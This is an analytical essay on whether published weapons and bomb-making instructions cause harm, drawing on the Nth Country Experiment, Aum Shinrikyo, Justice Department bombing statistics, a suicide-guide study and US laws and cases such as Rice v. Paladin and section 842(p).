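An appendix to the 1967 report estimated what building it would involve. Producing the plutonium would require a reactor and plants to process its fuel, which would typically cost $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, including fuel and the salaries of several hundred people. Turning the plutonium into five to ten weapons a year would require a separate complex of about ten buildings and another 400 staff.

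If a designer cost $50,000 a year in salary and overheads, a generous guess for 1967, three person-years would cost $150,000, or 0.25% of the price of the plutonium plant. The 400 people in the weapons complex would put in three person-years of work in less than three days. If a magazine had printed the whole design, the imaginary country would have saved $150,000 but still needed the $60 million plant and all the staff. It would also have saved little time, because the report predicted that plutonium production would determine the schedule, and the designers could work while the plant was being built.

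A group that steals or buys its material avoids the largest cost, so a design makes up more of what it still lacks. The museum describes a 2006 estimate by the arms control specialists Peter Zimmerman and Jeffrey Lewis that a terrorist bomb would cost about $5.4 million, including the uranium. That is less than a tenth of the price of the 1967 plutonium plant, even before adjusting for inflation. Selden thought such a bomb was possible for a group that was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. Al-Qaeda reportedly set aside only $2,000 to $4,000 for research on weapons of mass destruction, most of it for chemical weapons.

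Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) also concludes that material is the limiting factor. It counts only five new nuclear powers since the experiment, far fewer than Kennedy feared. One of them, China, tested its first bomb a few months after the experiment began. The slow spread is weak evidence of technical difficulty, since treaties and alliances gave many capable countries reasons not to try.

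### A Princeton student's paper

In 1976 a Princeton student named John Aristotle Phillips designed a nuclear bomb for a term paper in an arms control seminar taught by Harold Feiveson and the physicist Freeman Dyson. Dyson gave him an A. According to Lange, in *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, Phillips relied on public documents and a shrewd guess about one part, and proposed to build the bomb for $2,000, which evidently didn't include the plutonium.

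Phillips did not get everything from print. According to a letter in the Princeton Alumni Weekly, he said he solved his last difficulty, a practical one, by telephoning a company and asking. His paper is therefore a poor test of what someone can learn from a library. The Livermore experiment was much more careful in this respect, with its written requests and its list of possible leaks.

Accounts of what officials did about the paper conflict. TIME says that the federal government had to classify it and that Pakistani agents tried to kidnap Phillips. Lange says only that the French and the Pakistanis called to ask for a copy, which he politely refused, and mentions no action by the American government. Lange's less dramatic account is more likely. Dyson took the paper out of circulation himself, and the government does not seem to have seized it. Officials could have regarded it as Restricted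 Data without collecting a copy, which may be how the classification story began.

Dyson and Phillips willingly talked to the press because they thought people needed to hear that there were no secrets left. They publicised the fact that a student could produce a design, but kept the design itself private. In 1940, Breit's committee had accidentally ended up with a similar split between what was public and what was withheld.

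Wellerstein notes that critics raised the same objection to Phillips's design that he raises to the Livermore one. They also raised it to a design by Dmitri Rotow, who later found the declassified reports at Los Alamos. American and Soviet designers trusted their weapons because they had learned from thousands of test explosions, but a student has nothing comparable to check his work against.

### Skill that a text cannot convey

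In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that weapons designers rely heavily on tacit knowledge, which print leaves out. If countries stopped designing nuclear weapons and the last designers died without training anyone, they argue, the weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented. The textbooks would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to recover the skills by trial and error.

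Much of MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence comes from people who thought designing the bomb would be easy. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of their argument, recalls that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because the design work would be too simple. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff. The Soviets had Fuchs's detailed description and still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans. Britain, which had sent scientists to Los Alamos, took longer still. In the 1990s American designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they told MacKenzie and Spinardi that these could not replace human judgement. Only a few dozen people in the country had full design experience.

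The Soviet case is weak evidence. The Soviets had to build a plutonium industry in a country wrecked by war, so it is hard to say how much of the four years was due to missing skill. A better test would involve someone who had the documents and the material and lacked only the experience.

The early years of the Livermore weapons laboratory give some evidence of how far skilled readers can get with documents alone. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article by Dennis in a CIA journal, says that the government founded the laboratory in 1952 and gave it everything Los Alamos had written down, but its first two weapons tests failed. One explosion left the tower that held the device standing. This is imperfect evidence because Livermore was deliberately trying new designs. Dennis also cites press reports that China gave Pakistan blueprints and enough uranium for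 two bombs in 1982, and says that this seems to have done little to speed up the Pakistani programme.

None of this contradicts the Nth Country Experiment, because its physicists never had to make anything. Frank himself told his audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a bomb, but that most technical people would find it much harder to transfer the understanding behind them. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. Most of their evidence concerns governments that wanted dependable weapons, so it is a weaker guide to what a group willing to settle for a bad one might do.

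### Aum Shinrikyo

By the early 1990s the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of followers, a great deal of money, companies it could use to buy equipment, and science graduates who could read the published literature. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that a catastrophic war was coming, and the sect tried to obtain several kinds of weapon.

In 1993 the sect bought a sheep station in Western Australia, apparently hoping to mine uranium there, but its nuclear ambitions got no further. Its biological programme was larger and also failed. The sect released anthrax bacteria in Tokyo that year, but nobody is known to have fallen ill, and scientists later identified the bacteria as a strain used to vaccinate animals.

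The chemists did better, making the nerve agent sarin, which the sect used in Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. The two attacks killed about twenty people and injured thousands. The sect also built a plant to produce sarin in very large amounts, but it never worked as planned.

The sect's record only partly supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's view. As they would expect, published biology and trained graduates were not enough to produce a biological weapon, although the sect also had the wrong bacteria, which is a problem of material as much as skill. The sarin counts against the strongest version of their view, because the chemists made a weapon that killed people, apparently without an experienced weapons chemist to teach them. Still, the sect killed far fewer people than it had hoped to. It also had to work in secret, so its scientists could not easily show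 their plans to outside experts who might have spotted mistakes. Frank thought Dobson and Selden had lacked the same feedback.

Controls on popular weapons manuals would probably have made little difference to Aum, because its scientists had learned their chemistry and biology at university, from textbooks that no government was going to withdraw.

### When skill is built into equipment

Dennis warns that tacit knowledge may not last as a barrier, because skills can be turned into products. His example is the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Companies then built the procedure into machines, and now a scientist needs only to learn to use the machine. The same happened with particle accelerators. In the 1930s a laboratory that wanted an early accelerator called a cyclotron usually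 had to hire a student of its inventor, Ernest Lawrence, however many of his papers its staff had read. Today firms sell accelerators to factories.

If so, a text can become more dangerous after it is published. A reviewer who decides that a paper is safe because only twenty people have the skill to use it may no longer be right twenty years later. Dennis calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower". He expects it to make a programme fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but not to stop a determined country.

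The objection matters more in some fields than in others. Dobson and Selden had already managed to design a bomb with the computers of the 1960s. Better computers make design easier, but they do not help anyone obtain plutonium. In biology, a laboratory can now order materials and services that once took a specialist weeks of work, and researchers have begun to test whether AI systems can give novices some of the help a teacher would. Aum's failures are therefore weak evidence about what a similar group could do today.

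Equipment does not remove the need for skill altogether. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that Iraq was among the most successful at buying key machinery for its nuclear programme, but still needed time to learn how to run it. Unlike the mail-order firms, a company that sells specialised equipment can also check who is ordering it and refuse to sell. Libya reportedly found a willing seller in the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan and arranged to buy a complete system for producing nuclear weapons, but Dennis points out that it would have depended on its supplier for all the skills needed to assemble a bomb.

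## Do printed instructions lead to more violence?

Aum's chemists had university training and little need of a manual, but legislators usually worry about untrained people who might get their start from a book. The US Department of Justice (1997) made the main official attempt to find out whether such books lead to more bombings, in a report Congress ordered after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The department found many manuals and many criminals who owned them, but it did not find out how many of the crimes would have happened without the manuals.

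### What the Justice Department counted

A quick search of the Library of Congress turned up at least 50 publications mostly about making bombs and similar weapons. The FBI's Explosives Unit had collected about 48 underground titles, all easy to buy. A member of the department's committee found more than 110 texts on a single website. The department also listed works for soldiers, road builders and farmers, including a 1918 guide to clearing rocks from land, and thought them just as useful to a bomber.

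Officials searched investigators' files for evidence that bombers had used published instructions. Between 1985 and June 1996, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF), which investigates bombings alongside the FBI, recovered literature that suspects had obtained from the internet in at least 30 bombings and four attempts. ATF's yearly figures, reprinted in the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *Explosives incidents reported to or investigated by the Bureau* (1996), add up to about 22,850 bombings and attempts from 1985 to 1995, so the 34 cases are about one in 670. The true share was probably higher, because police can search a home only when they have a suspect, and the count leaves out printed books. Few Americans were online for most of those years.

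The department knew of nobody who had produced a nuclear explosion from published instructions, but it knew of about 117 threats to set off a nuclear device since 1970. About half of them contained sketches, information or phrases from public sources, including technical reference works and thrillers. Print mainly helped these people write a frightening letter, and a novel may be nearly as useful for that as a physics book. Such letters do some harm, because officials have to work out whether the writer could carry out the threat.

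The FBI counted almost four times as many bombings in 1994 as in 1984. The department admitted that it had "no empirical data" on how much of the recent increase, if any, came from the wider availability of instructions. Even so, its report's language became firmer. It first concluded that manuals "may play a significant role" in helping criminals. About a page later, it passed on the FBI's and ATF's expectation that manuals would "continue to play a significant role", although it had not shown that they already did.

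Other writers of the time offered no better evidence. Reed (1996), in *Publishing Do-It-Yourself Munitions Books Increases the Risk of Terrorism*, says that the manuals threaten Americans' safety, but mentions no data in the abstract. Reed also says there that radicals have "disaffected chemistry students" to help them, which suggests they could manage without the manuals. The National Research Council's *Marking, Rendering Inert, and Licensing of Explosive Materials* (1997) says that information on the internet was "compounding the bombing threat", but the table beside this remark shows that bombings had fallen by almost a fifth in the latest year.

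### Why a manual in a suspect's home proves little

The Justice Department called possession of a manual "strong circumstantial evidence" that a bomber had used it. As examples, it summarised eight federal court cases in a line each. In four, investigators had simply found instructions among the defendants' belongings. In the other four, the bomber had read a manual, bought one to learn from, or used one. But one of these bombers worked from a Marine Corps training manual, and another consulted his books in a police academy's library.

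Some of the best evidence in this report that a reader used printed instructions concerns *Reader's Digest*. In August 1993 the magazine described the hunt for the man who had murdered a federal judge, Robert Vance, and a lawyer, Robert Robinson, with mail bombs. A suspect in a later bombing case in Topeka, Kansas, admitted to investigators that he had built his device from the article. Police had found a copy of *The Anarchist Cookbook* in the home of the murderer, Walter Leroy Moody, but this is weaker evidence, since Moody had been convicted in 1972 over an earlier bomb and did not need to start from a book in 1989.

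The role of printed instructions in the World Trade Center bombing of February 1993 is also unclear. The Justice Department says that people connected with the attack had manuals copied from American books, which "suggests" that they consulted them. The FBI Bomb Data Center's *1993 Bomb Summary* reports that one conspirator, Mohammed Ajaj, was carrying books and videotapes on bomb construction when immigration officers detained him on his arrival in 1992, and that he was in jail on the day of the attack. It is unclear whether the people who built the bomb had his copies when they did so. The summary also reports that another conspirator, Nidal Ayyad, had a degree in chemical engineering, so he could have learned a lot from ordinary textbooks.

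A few of the department's cases are stronger. In 1995 the FBI arrested three people in Oklahoma who were following a manual's instructions for a bomb. Members of a Minnesota tax protest group learned from a mail-order pamphlet how to make a poison, and were discussing which officials to kill with it when the FBI stopped them. These people plainly used what they had read, but what they would have done without it is a separate question. An example with made-up figures shows how much the answer matters.

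In an invented example, a country has 10 million adults, of whom 100,000, or 1 per cent, own a weapons manual. In one year 100 adults carry out bombings, and police find manuals in the homes of 30 of them. An owner is then about 42 times as likely to be a bomber as a non-owner (30 in 100,000, against 70 in 9.9 million).

Even so, 99,970 of the owners bombed nobody. The comparison also doesn't show whether the manual turned readers into bombers or whether people who already wanted to bomb something bought the manual. Similarly, people who own wedding magazines are much more likely than others to marry within a year, because people who are already planning a wedding buy them.

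Now suppose we could somehow learn what the 30 owners would have done if the manual had never existed:

| What the owner would have done (invented figures) | Owners |
|---|---|
| Built a similar bomb from another source | 15 |
| Built it from what he already knew | 8 |
| Attacked in some other way | 4 |
| Given up | 3 |

Without the manual, the country would have had 93 bombings instead of 100, plus four attacks of another kind. Police found the manual in 30 per cent of cases, but it made the difference between an attack and no attack in only 3 per cent. If 20 of the owners would have abandoned their attacks without it, the figure would be 20 per cent and the case for controlling the book would be much stronger, but police records would be the same.

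The records also don't show any bombings that bad manuals prevented. Some people who could have built a working bomb from a good textbook may have trusted a bad manual instead and failed. They would not be among the 100 bombers.

The Justice Department could not have done even the first half of this calculation, because it had no figure for how many law-abiding people owned manuals. Sales of the most famous one are still uncertain. Individual cases sometimes provide better evidence, since a suspect may explain how he learned, or his device may repeat a mistake that appears in only one text. But this shows only that he used the text, and investigators have little reason to ask what he would have done without it.

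### What the bombing totals show

People who worry about the manuals often say that criminal bombings in the United States rose from 1,699 in 1989 to 3,163 in 1994. The 1989 figure is ATF's; the FBI counted only 1,208 that year, according to the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *Bombing incidents known to police* (1996). The two agencies' totals matched from 1992 onwards.

| Year | FBI: bombings and attempts | ATF: bombings and attempts | Explosive bombs that went off |
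|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 2,074 | no figure | 1,088 (FBI) |
| 1983 | 687 | 910 | 442 (FBI), 575 (ATF) |
| 1989 | 1,208 | 1,699 | 641 (FBI), 1,065 (ATF) |
| 1994 | 3,163 | 3,163 | 1,916 (both) |
| 2025 | no separate count | no comparable figure | 254 (ATF) |

The first two columns include firebombs and failed attempts. Only the last column, which leaves them out, can be roughly compared with 2025.

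Bombings rose by 162 per cent between 1989 and 1994 according to the FBI's figures, and by 86 per cent according to ATF's. Part of the FBI's increase probably came from the Bureau starting to record incidents that ATF already knew about. Between 1990 and 1991 the FBI's total rose by 58 per cent and ATF's by only 21 per cent, which left the two almost equal. The FBI also changed its counting rules in 1990. The note on the change reads as if hoaxes and recovered devices now counted as bombings, but the Bomb Data Center listed 404 hoaxes and 811 recoveries separately from its 2,980 bombings in 1993. So this change explains little of the rise, and even ATF's figures show a large real increase.

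The choice of starting year matters even more. The Justice Department's fourfold rise is measured from 1984, just after the lowest year in the FBI's series. Measured from 1975, the rise to 1994 is about 50 per cent. Bombings fell by two-thirds between 1975 and the low point, although *The Anarchist Cookbook* was on sale the whole time and the mail-order firms were adding to their lists. This suggests that more manuals on the market did not reliably mean more bombings.

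The internet raises the same problem. Bombings fell from their 1994 peak just as the public was getting online. The FBI Bomb Data Center's *1998 Bombing Incidents* (1999) records 2,300 bombings for 1998, 4 per cent more than the year before but 27 per cent below 1994. By the early 2000s the FBI was receiving about 900 reports a year and ATF about 700.

Those two numbers cover the same years, so the two counts had diverged again. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Arson and Explosives Intelligence Databases* (2004) found that local police were confused about where to report and sometimes reported the same incident to both the FBI and ATF. Auditors checked 7,481 entries in the FBI's database and found errors in almost 10 per cent. At least 770 incident reports had gone more than four years without being entered. ATF's records were much more accurate, and in August 2004 the Attorney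 General ordered the agencies to merge their databases under ATF.

ATF's *2025 Explosives Incident Report* (2025) records 702 explosions, of which it classes 254 as bombings, 15 per cent fewer than in 2024. Comparing 254 with the famous figure of 3,163 exaggerates the fall, because the definition has narrowed. As late as 2006, the United States Bomb Data Center, which ATF runs, counted firebombs that went off as bombings. The 2025 definition mentions neither firebombs nor failed attempts. The fairer comparison is with the 1,916 explosive bombs that went off in 1994, which still shows a fall of 87 per cent.

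Missing reports could account for some of this fall, since state and local agencies report voluntarily, and ATF says that changes in reporting may have lowered its overall totals in 2025. Investigators also could not determine the cause of 221 explosions that year, and 32 had no category. Even if all of these were bombings, the total would be 507, about a quarter of the 1994 figure. Reporting would have to be far less complete than in 1994 to explain the whole fall.

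Bombings fell between 1994 and 2025, even though far more people could find instructions by the end of that period. This is decent evidence that the number of bombings doesn't simply rise with the number of people who can read instructions. It doesn't show that instructions do no harm, because policing, controls on explosives and the number of people who wanted to bomb anything were also changing. Bombings may have fallen further without the internet. For the same reason, the rise in bombings before 1994 doesn't show that manuals caused more of them.

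Yearly totals are also a poor guide to the worst attacks. In 1995 the FBI counted 2,577 bombings and attempted bombings, which killed 193 people, 168 of them in Oklahoma City. A manual that helped with one attack like that and had no effect on the others would do terrible harm without noticeably changing the yearly number of bombings.

The 2025 report has a category for "bomb-making information", which accounts for 17 of 8,523 recoveries of explosives and related items. These figures don't show what share of bombers use instructions, because many of the recoveries had nothing to do with bombers, and an officer who finds a device and a document may well record only the device.

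### Boston and London

On 15 April 2013 the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev set off two homemade bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring more than 260. According to the indictment, Dzhokhar had earlier downloaded the issue of *Inspire*, al-Qaeda's English-language magazine, that contained the bomb-making article. NBC News' *Tsarnaevs Used Christmas Lights in Boston Marathon Bombs* reports the stronger claim that the brothers closely followed a process in the magazine.

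The brothers may have had help, which would make the magazine less important than this account suggests. In May 2014 prosecutors wrote that the brothers would have struggled to make such sophisticated bombs unless someone had trained or helped them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tsarnaevs may have had help in Boston Marathon attack, prosecutors say* (2014). Time adds that searches had found no significant traces of the bombs' explosive filling at places connected with the brothers.

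But prosecutors had a reason to stress that the brothers might have had help. Dzhokhar's lawyers wanted the court to throw out what he had told investigators in hospital, and the government was defending the interview partly on the ground that accomplices might still be at large. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal, he said in that interview that he and his brother had built the bombs themselves. No court has convicted anyone else of building them. Thompson (2020), the judge who wrote the opinion on Dzhokhar's appeal, describes an attack by two brothers.

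*Inspire* probably did help the brothers. A downloaded copy shows only that they had the magazine, but the resemblance between its instructions and their devices is much more specific evidence that they used it. It is harder to say what they would have done without it. Similar instructions were circulating on jihadist websites before *Inspire* existed, so they could perhaps have found something else. But *Inspire* was written in plain English for people like them, and someone who has to search foreign forums for a reliable text may give up or attract attention.

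A London case gives clearer evidence that a text can be enough without a teacher. In April 1999 David Copeland, a neo-Nazi, set off three bombs in the city, killing three people and injuring about 140. He had downloaded manuals from the internet, and nobody seems to have taught him. He found the instructions too hard at first and later settled for something simpler. The manuals therefore helped him somewhat, but he also needed patience, and he might have managed with a library book.

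### When the instructions fail

Readers of published instructions often hurt only themselves. In August 1996 two boys in North Attleboro, Massachusetts, aged 11 and 14, suffered bad burns while following instructions they had found online. The Justice Department quotes an internet user who complained that a posted recipe had nearly blown his arms off. In May 2008 Nicky Reilly, who had learned from online material and been encouraged by extremists he met online, tried to bomb a restaurant in Exeter, England, but injured only himself.

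The political scientist Michael Kenney studied Islamist militants in Britain and Spain and argued in 2010 that the internet was a poor substitute for training. He thought a website could pass on technical facts but not tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi had made a similar argument about print and the knowledge of nuclear weapons designers.

Failed plots partly support Kenney. In June 2007 a doctor and an engineer left two car bombs in central London, and neither went off. Both men were well educated, so they had probably read their instructions carefully enough. But Faisal Shahzad's car bomb in Times Square, New York, also failed in 2010, although he said he had spent several days learning to make bombs in Pakistan. Copeland killed three people without having had a teacher. Training probably improves the odds, but we can't tell by how much from a handful of famous cases.

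Nobody can work out how often people who try a recipe fail, because those who get nothing and lose interest rarely tell the police. The FBI reported that 19 per cent of devices in 1993 failed to go off, but this figure covers only devices that somebody found, and it doesn't separate people who had read manuals from people who hadn't. ATF's reports for 2021 to 2025 list 59 suspects injured and 13 killed in explosions, but they don't record how any of them had learned. The department's warning about "youthful experimentation" is perhaps its best-supported worry, because a child who copies a bad recipe can get hurt without meaning to harm anyone.

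### A study with a before and after

A study of a different kind of manual, a guide to suicide, comes closer to measuring a text's effect. An American publisher released the guide in 1991 for people with terminal illnesses, and it became a bestseller. In a 1993 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the psychiatrist Peter Marzuk and colleagues compared suicides in New York City in the year before the book appeared with those in the year after.

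Deaths by a method the book recommended rose from 8 to 33. Investigators found a copy of the book at the scene of nine of these 33 deaths. The total number of suicides in the city did not change significantly.

The rise in that one method is strong evidence that the book affected what people did. The method had been rare, the increase was large and came at the right time, and the copies link some of the deaths directly to the text. The study had no comparison city, so other factors, such as the heavy news coverage of the book, could have contributed. But it is hard to think of an explanation unrelated to the book.

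The steady total fits the view that people who would have died anyway changed their method, but it is weak evidence for it. New York had roughly 600 suicides a year at the time, and a number of that size can easily vary by 25 from year to year by chance, so the book could have caused all 25 of the additional deaths without clearly raising the total. The same group later looked at national figures and again found more deaths by the book's methods and no overall rise, but an even larger effect could go unnoticed in a national total of about 30,000.

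A book that leads someone to a more dangerous method of suicide can also cause a death, even if that person would have made an attempt without it. Most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. The equivalent in the invented example is a bomber who would have attacked anyway, but with a weaker bomb.

Nobody seems to have managed a study like Marzuk's for a weapons manual. Marzuk knew when the book was published, could trace a rare method to it, and had records of nearly every death. *Inspire* also had a known publication date and recognisable instructions, but so few attacks followed it that one more or one fewer would change the result.

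## When can a publisher, a seller or a reader be punished?

Without proof that manuals cause bombings, legislators in the United States, Britain and Australia assumed that some instructions help some people do serious harm, but they aimed their laws at different people. American prosecutors must show what the person who passed on the instructions intended or knew. British prosecutors can charge the reader, who then needs a reasonable excuse. Australian officials can ban a title from sale whatever its author or seller intended.

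| Law | Who risks punishment | What prosecutors must prove | Longest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: 18 U.S.C. 842(p), 1999 | Anyone who teaches or distributes | He meant the information for a federal crime of violence, or knew that the recipient did | 20 years |
| UK: Terrorism Act 2000, section 58 | Anyone who collects, possesses or views | The information is of a kind useful to terrorists, and he knew what kind it was | 15 years |
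| Australia: classification laws | Mainly sellers and importers | He dealt in a title that officials refuse to classify | Varies by state |

### Advocacy and instruction in American law

American courts protect people who recommend violence in general terms. The Supreme Court set the present test in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). An Ohio court had convicted Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, of advocating violence after he invited a television crew to film a rally where he talked of taking revenge on the government. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction and held that a state can punish advocacy only when the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

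A printed manual almost never meets the *Brandenburg* test, because its buyer may not open it for a year. Many manuals also don't advocate anything, but explain how to do something and leave the reader to decide whether to do it. It was therefore unclear whether the test protected such books almost completely or did not apply to them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), a guide for members of Congress, describes cases on both sides of this question. In the 1950s and 1960s the Supreme Court distinguished between teaching that a violent revolution would be justified and training a group to carry one out. Lower courts later refused to protect a tax adviser whose seminars led clients to claim fraudulent deductions, a man who gave a particular person instructions for making illegal drugs, and people who taught a group to build bombs for an expected riot. In each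 of these cases the teacher was helping identifiable people with a definite crime. But in 2002 the Supreme Court repeated that the government may not ban speech because it makes a crime more likely "at some indefinite future time", which is roughly the danger posed by a manual on sale in a shop.

### What conspiracy and accomplice law left out

Someone who gives a bomber instructions can already face charges as a conspirator or an accomplice. Suppose a man sends bomb-making instructions to an acquaintance who has told him he wants to blow up an office. If the two agreed on the attack, they have conspired. But the sender may have agreed to nothing and may not care what happens to the office.

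The sender is also hard to convict of aiding and abetting. Prosecutors generally have to show that an accomplice wanted the crime to succeed, and somebody must have committed or attempted it. If the police arrest the acquaintance while he is still reading, there may be no crime for the sender to have aided. The sender isn't guilty of solicitation either, because he never urged anyone to commit a crime.

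Congress had already passed narrower laws against some of this conduct. One prohibited teaching people to make explosives for use in a civil disorder, and another prohibited material support for terrorism. Neither clearly applied to teaching a man who wanted to bomb his former employer. In its 1997 report, the Justice Department concluded that no existing federal law was a satisfactory basis for prosecuting some of the cases that worried senators.

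### Senator Feinstein's proposal

Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb on the internet, according to the Congressional Research Service. That June, Senator Dianne Feinstein of California proposed making it a crime to teach bomb-making or distribute information about it if the teacher or distributor "intends or knows" that someone will use it for a crime. Senator Orrin Hatch pointed out that explosives manufacturers teach people to make explosives all the time, for good reasons. The Senate approved the amendment anyway, as part of a large bill on terrorism.

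Negotiators from the two houses then removed the proposal, and Congress ordered the Justice Department to study the subject instead. Senate supporters added the proposal to the defence bills of 1996 and 1997, and negotiators removed it both times. In 1998 the supporters attached it to a private bill to benefit the Kerr-McGee Corporation, an energy and chemicals company, but the bill made no progress that year.

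The department's report had meanwhile given Feinstein some help. Its evidence that manuals cause crime was weak, but its legal analysis was more careful. The department thought the government could rarely punish people for spreading truthful information that they had obtained lawfully, even if it was dangerous. But the government could punish speech that was part of a criminal transaction, as it already did with conspirators and accomplices. The department therefore recommended two offences, one for distributors who intend the information to help someone commit a crime, and another for distributors who know that "a particular recipient" intends to use it for one.

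The department's reference to a particular recipient was an important improvement because it requires the publisher to know about a particular reader's plans. Under Feinstein's original wording, prosecutors could have argued that a publisher who sells 50,000 copies of a manual knows that some buyer will misuse it.

The revised proposal passed both houses in 1999 with little comment, still attached to the Kerr-McGee bill, and became section 842(p) of title 18 of the US Code. Congress narrowed it further by leaving out state crimes, some of which the department had wanted to include. The section covers explosives, other destructive devices, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. It doesn't cover instructions for killing someone with an ordinary pistol, so it would have been little use against the publisher in the best-known American lawsuit over a manual.

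### *Hit Man*

On 3 March 1993 James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders, at the Horns' home in Maryland. Mildred's former husband, Lawrence Horn, had hired him. Lawrence hoped to inherit the settlement of about $2 million that Trevor had received after a medical accident left him severely disabled. Juries convicted both men of murder.

Perry owned a copy of *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors*, which Paladin Press had published in 1983 under a pseudonym and which was presented as a guide to killing for money. According to Quimbee's *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc*, a summary for law students, Paladin's catalogue advertisement was written to entice criminals to buy the book and follow it. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for helping Perry, and their lawyers listed many similarities between the book's advice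 and his actions.

Paladin then agreed, for the purposes of the judge's decision, that it had "intended to attract and assist criminals and would-be criminals", that it had intended and known that such people would use the book to plan and carry out contract murders, and that it had assisted Perry. Paladin said that it also had other customers in mind, such as novelists and police officers. It made these concessions because it wanted a ruling that the First Amendment protected the book even on the worst possible facts, which would spare it a trial.

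In 1996 the trial judge ruled for Paladin because the book did not incite imminent violence under *Brandenburg*. In November 1997 the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland and four other states, reversed the ruling. Judge Michael Luttig wrote that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy but not detailed instructions from someone who means to help a murderer. A person who aids a crime does not escape liability because he used words to do it. In Luttig's view, it also did not matter that Paladin had given the instructions in print and had never met Perry.

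Luttig also tried to limit the ruling's effect on other publishers. News organisations had told the court they feared lawsuits whenever a criminal copied something from a report or a film. He answered that broadcasters and newspapers would hardly ever intend to help the criminal. He added that the First Amendment might sometimes prevent liability where a publisher merely knew or could foresee that someone would misuse its information.

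The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1998. Paladin settled in May 1999, shortly before the trial was due to begin. The families received several million dollars, and Paladin agreed to stop publishing *Hit Man* and to hand over its remaining copies. The case ended without a jury deciding what the publisher had intended. The two sides also did not have to argue over whether the hired killer would have managed without the book, because Paladin had already conceded that it had helped him.

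Another publisher is unlikely to make the same concessions. Without them a plaintiff would have to prove intent, though Luttig thought a jury could infer it in this case from the book's text, its advertising and its lack of any obvious lawful use. *Hit Man* was unusually easy to judge by these standards. A reprinted army manual has plenty of lawful readers, and most of the mail-order firms described their books as information for study. The ruling therefore threatens fairly few publishers, those who can be shown to have sought criminals as customers.

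Prosecutors have nevertheless tried to use the Paladin ruling in cases that have nothing to do with manuals. In 2025 they charged a Virginia man, Peter Stinson, in a case about political speech and asked the judge to read the jury an instruction on the First Amendment. His lawyers objected in *Defendant's Objection to the Government's Proposed First Amendment Instruction* (2025) that the instruction quoted long passages from the ruling and had little to do with the facts of his case. Their complaint looks reasonable, because Luttig was explaining why detailed technical help differs from political advocacy.

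### An encyclopedia, a posting and a private lesson

Under section 842(p), the publisher of an encyclopedia with an article on explosives is safe, because it does not intend its readers to commit crimes and does not know what any particular reader is planning. That would change if a customer ordered the relevant volume in a letter saying he was going to bomb a courthouse. An editor who read the letter and sent him the book would be in real danger of prosecution. It would be no defence that any library could have lent him the same volume, since the section does not require that the recipient lacked other sources.

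An anonymous posting on the internet is harder to judge. The person who posted it usually doesn't know who will read it, so prosecutors have to rely on the poster's intent, and the words around the instructions may be evidence of that. In 2010 Emerson Begolly, a student in Pennsylvania, posted a long document on explosives to a jihadist forum where he had also been urging readers to attack Americans. Prosecutors charged him under section 842(p), and he later pleaded guilty to soliciting violence and to a firearms offence. If someone posts the same document without comment, a jury has very little evidence of intent.

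The government is now testing how far the section applies to material posted for the general public. In May 2026 a grand jury indicted Jordan Derrick, a Missouri man who had posted social media videos about making explosives. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sweet Springs, Missouri Man Indicted for Engaging in Business of Manufacturing Explosives*, Shamsud-Din Jabbar, who attacked a crowd in New Orleans on 1 January 2025, had downloaded some of the videos and built devices consistent with them. The devices did not go off. Investigators also say that after an explosion at his Missouri house in May 2026, a man told them he had learned from online tutorials, which they believe were Derrick's.

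Prosecutors have yet to prove any of this in court. Derrick, who was still in jail awaiting trial, told Williams in *FBI arrests YouTube personality because a dead terrorist found him interesting* that he had never met or heard from Jabbar. If that is true, the link to New Orleans is good evidence that the videos were dangerous, but almost no evidence of Derrick's intentions. Prosecutors would need other evidence that he made the videos to help people commit violent crimes. He also faces three charges, over making explosives and possessing devices and components, that do not depend on what his viewers did.

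Congress wrote the second offence for cases in which the person sending instructions knows what the recipient plans to do with them. Christopher Arthur of North Carolina ran a business called Tackleberry Solutions, which sold manuals and training for resisting a tyrannical government. In 2020, after a fatal incident involving one of his customers, Joshua Blessed, the FBI searched the customer's home in Virginia. Agents found six of Arthur's manuals and 14 live bombs identical to ones the manuals described.

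Arthur's indictment did not charge him for selling those manuals, presumably because it would have been hard to show that he knew what Blessed was planning. Instead, the FBI sent an informant, whom it called Buckshot, to ask for training. Buckshot said federal agents had been to his house and would probably return, and he wanted to be ready. Arthur spent three hours teaching him how to use explosives against them. A jury convicted Arthur in two hours, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison, 20 for the lesson and the rest for illegal weapons.

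In December 2025 the Fourth Circuit upheld the conviction by two votes to one. Judge Agee wrote in *United States of America v. Christopher Clark Arthur* (2025) that the First Amendment does not protect such teaching because it is integral to a crime, much like aiding and abetting. He relied partly on the Paladin ruling. He acknowledged that an accomplice normally has to share the criminal's purpose, while a teacher under the second offence need only know of it. But he called this "a distinction without a difference".

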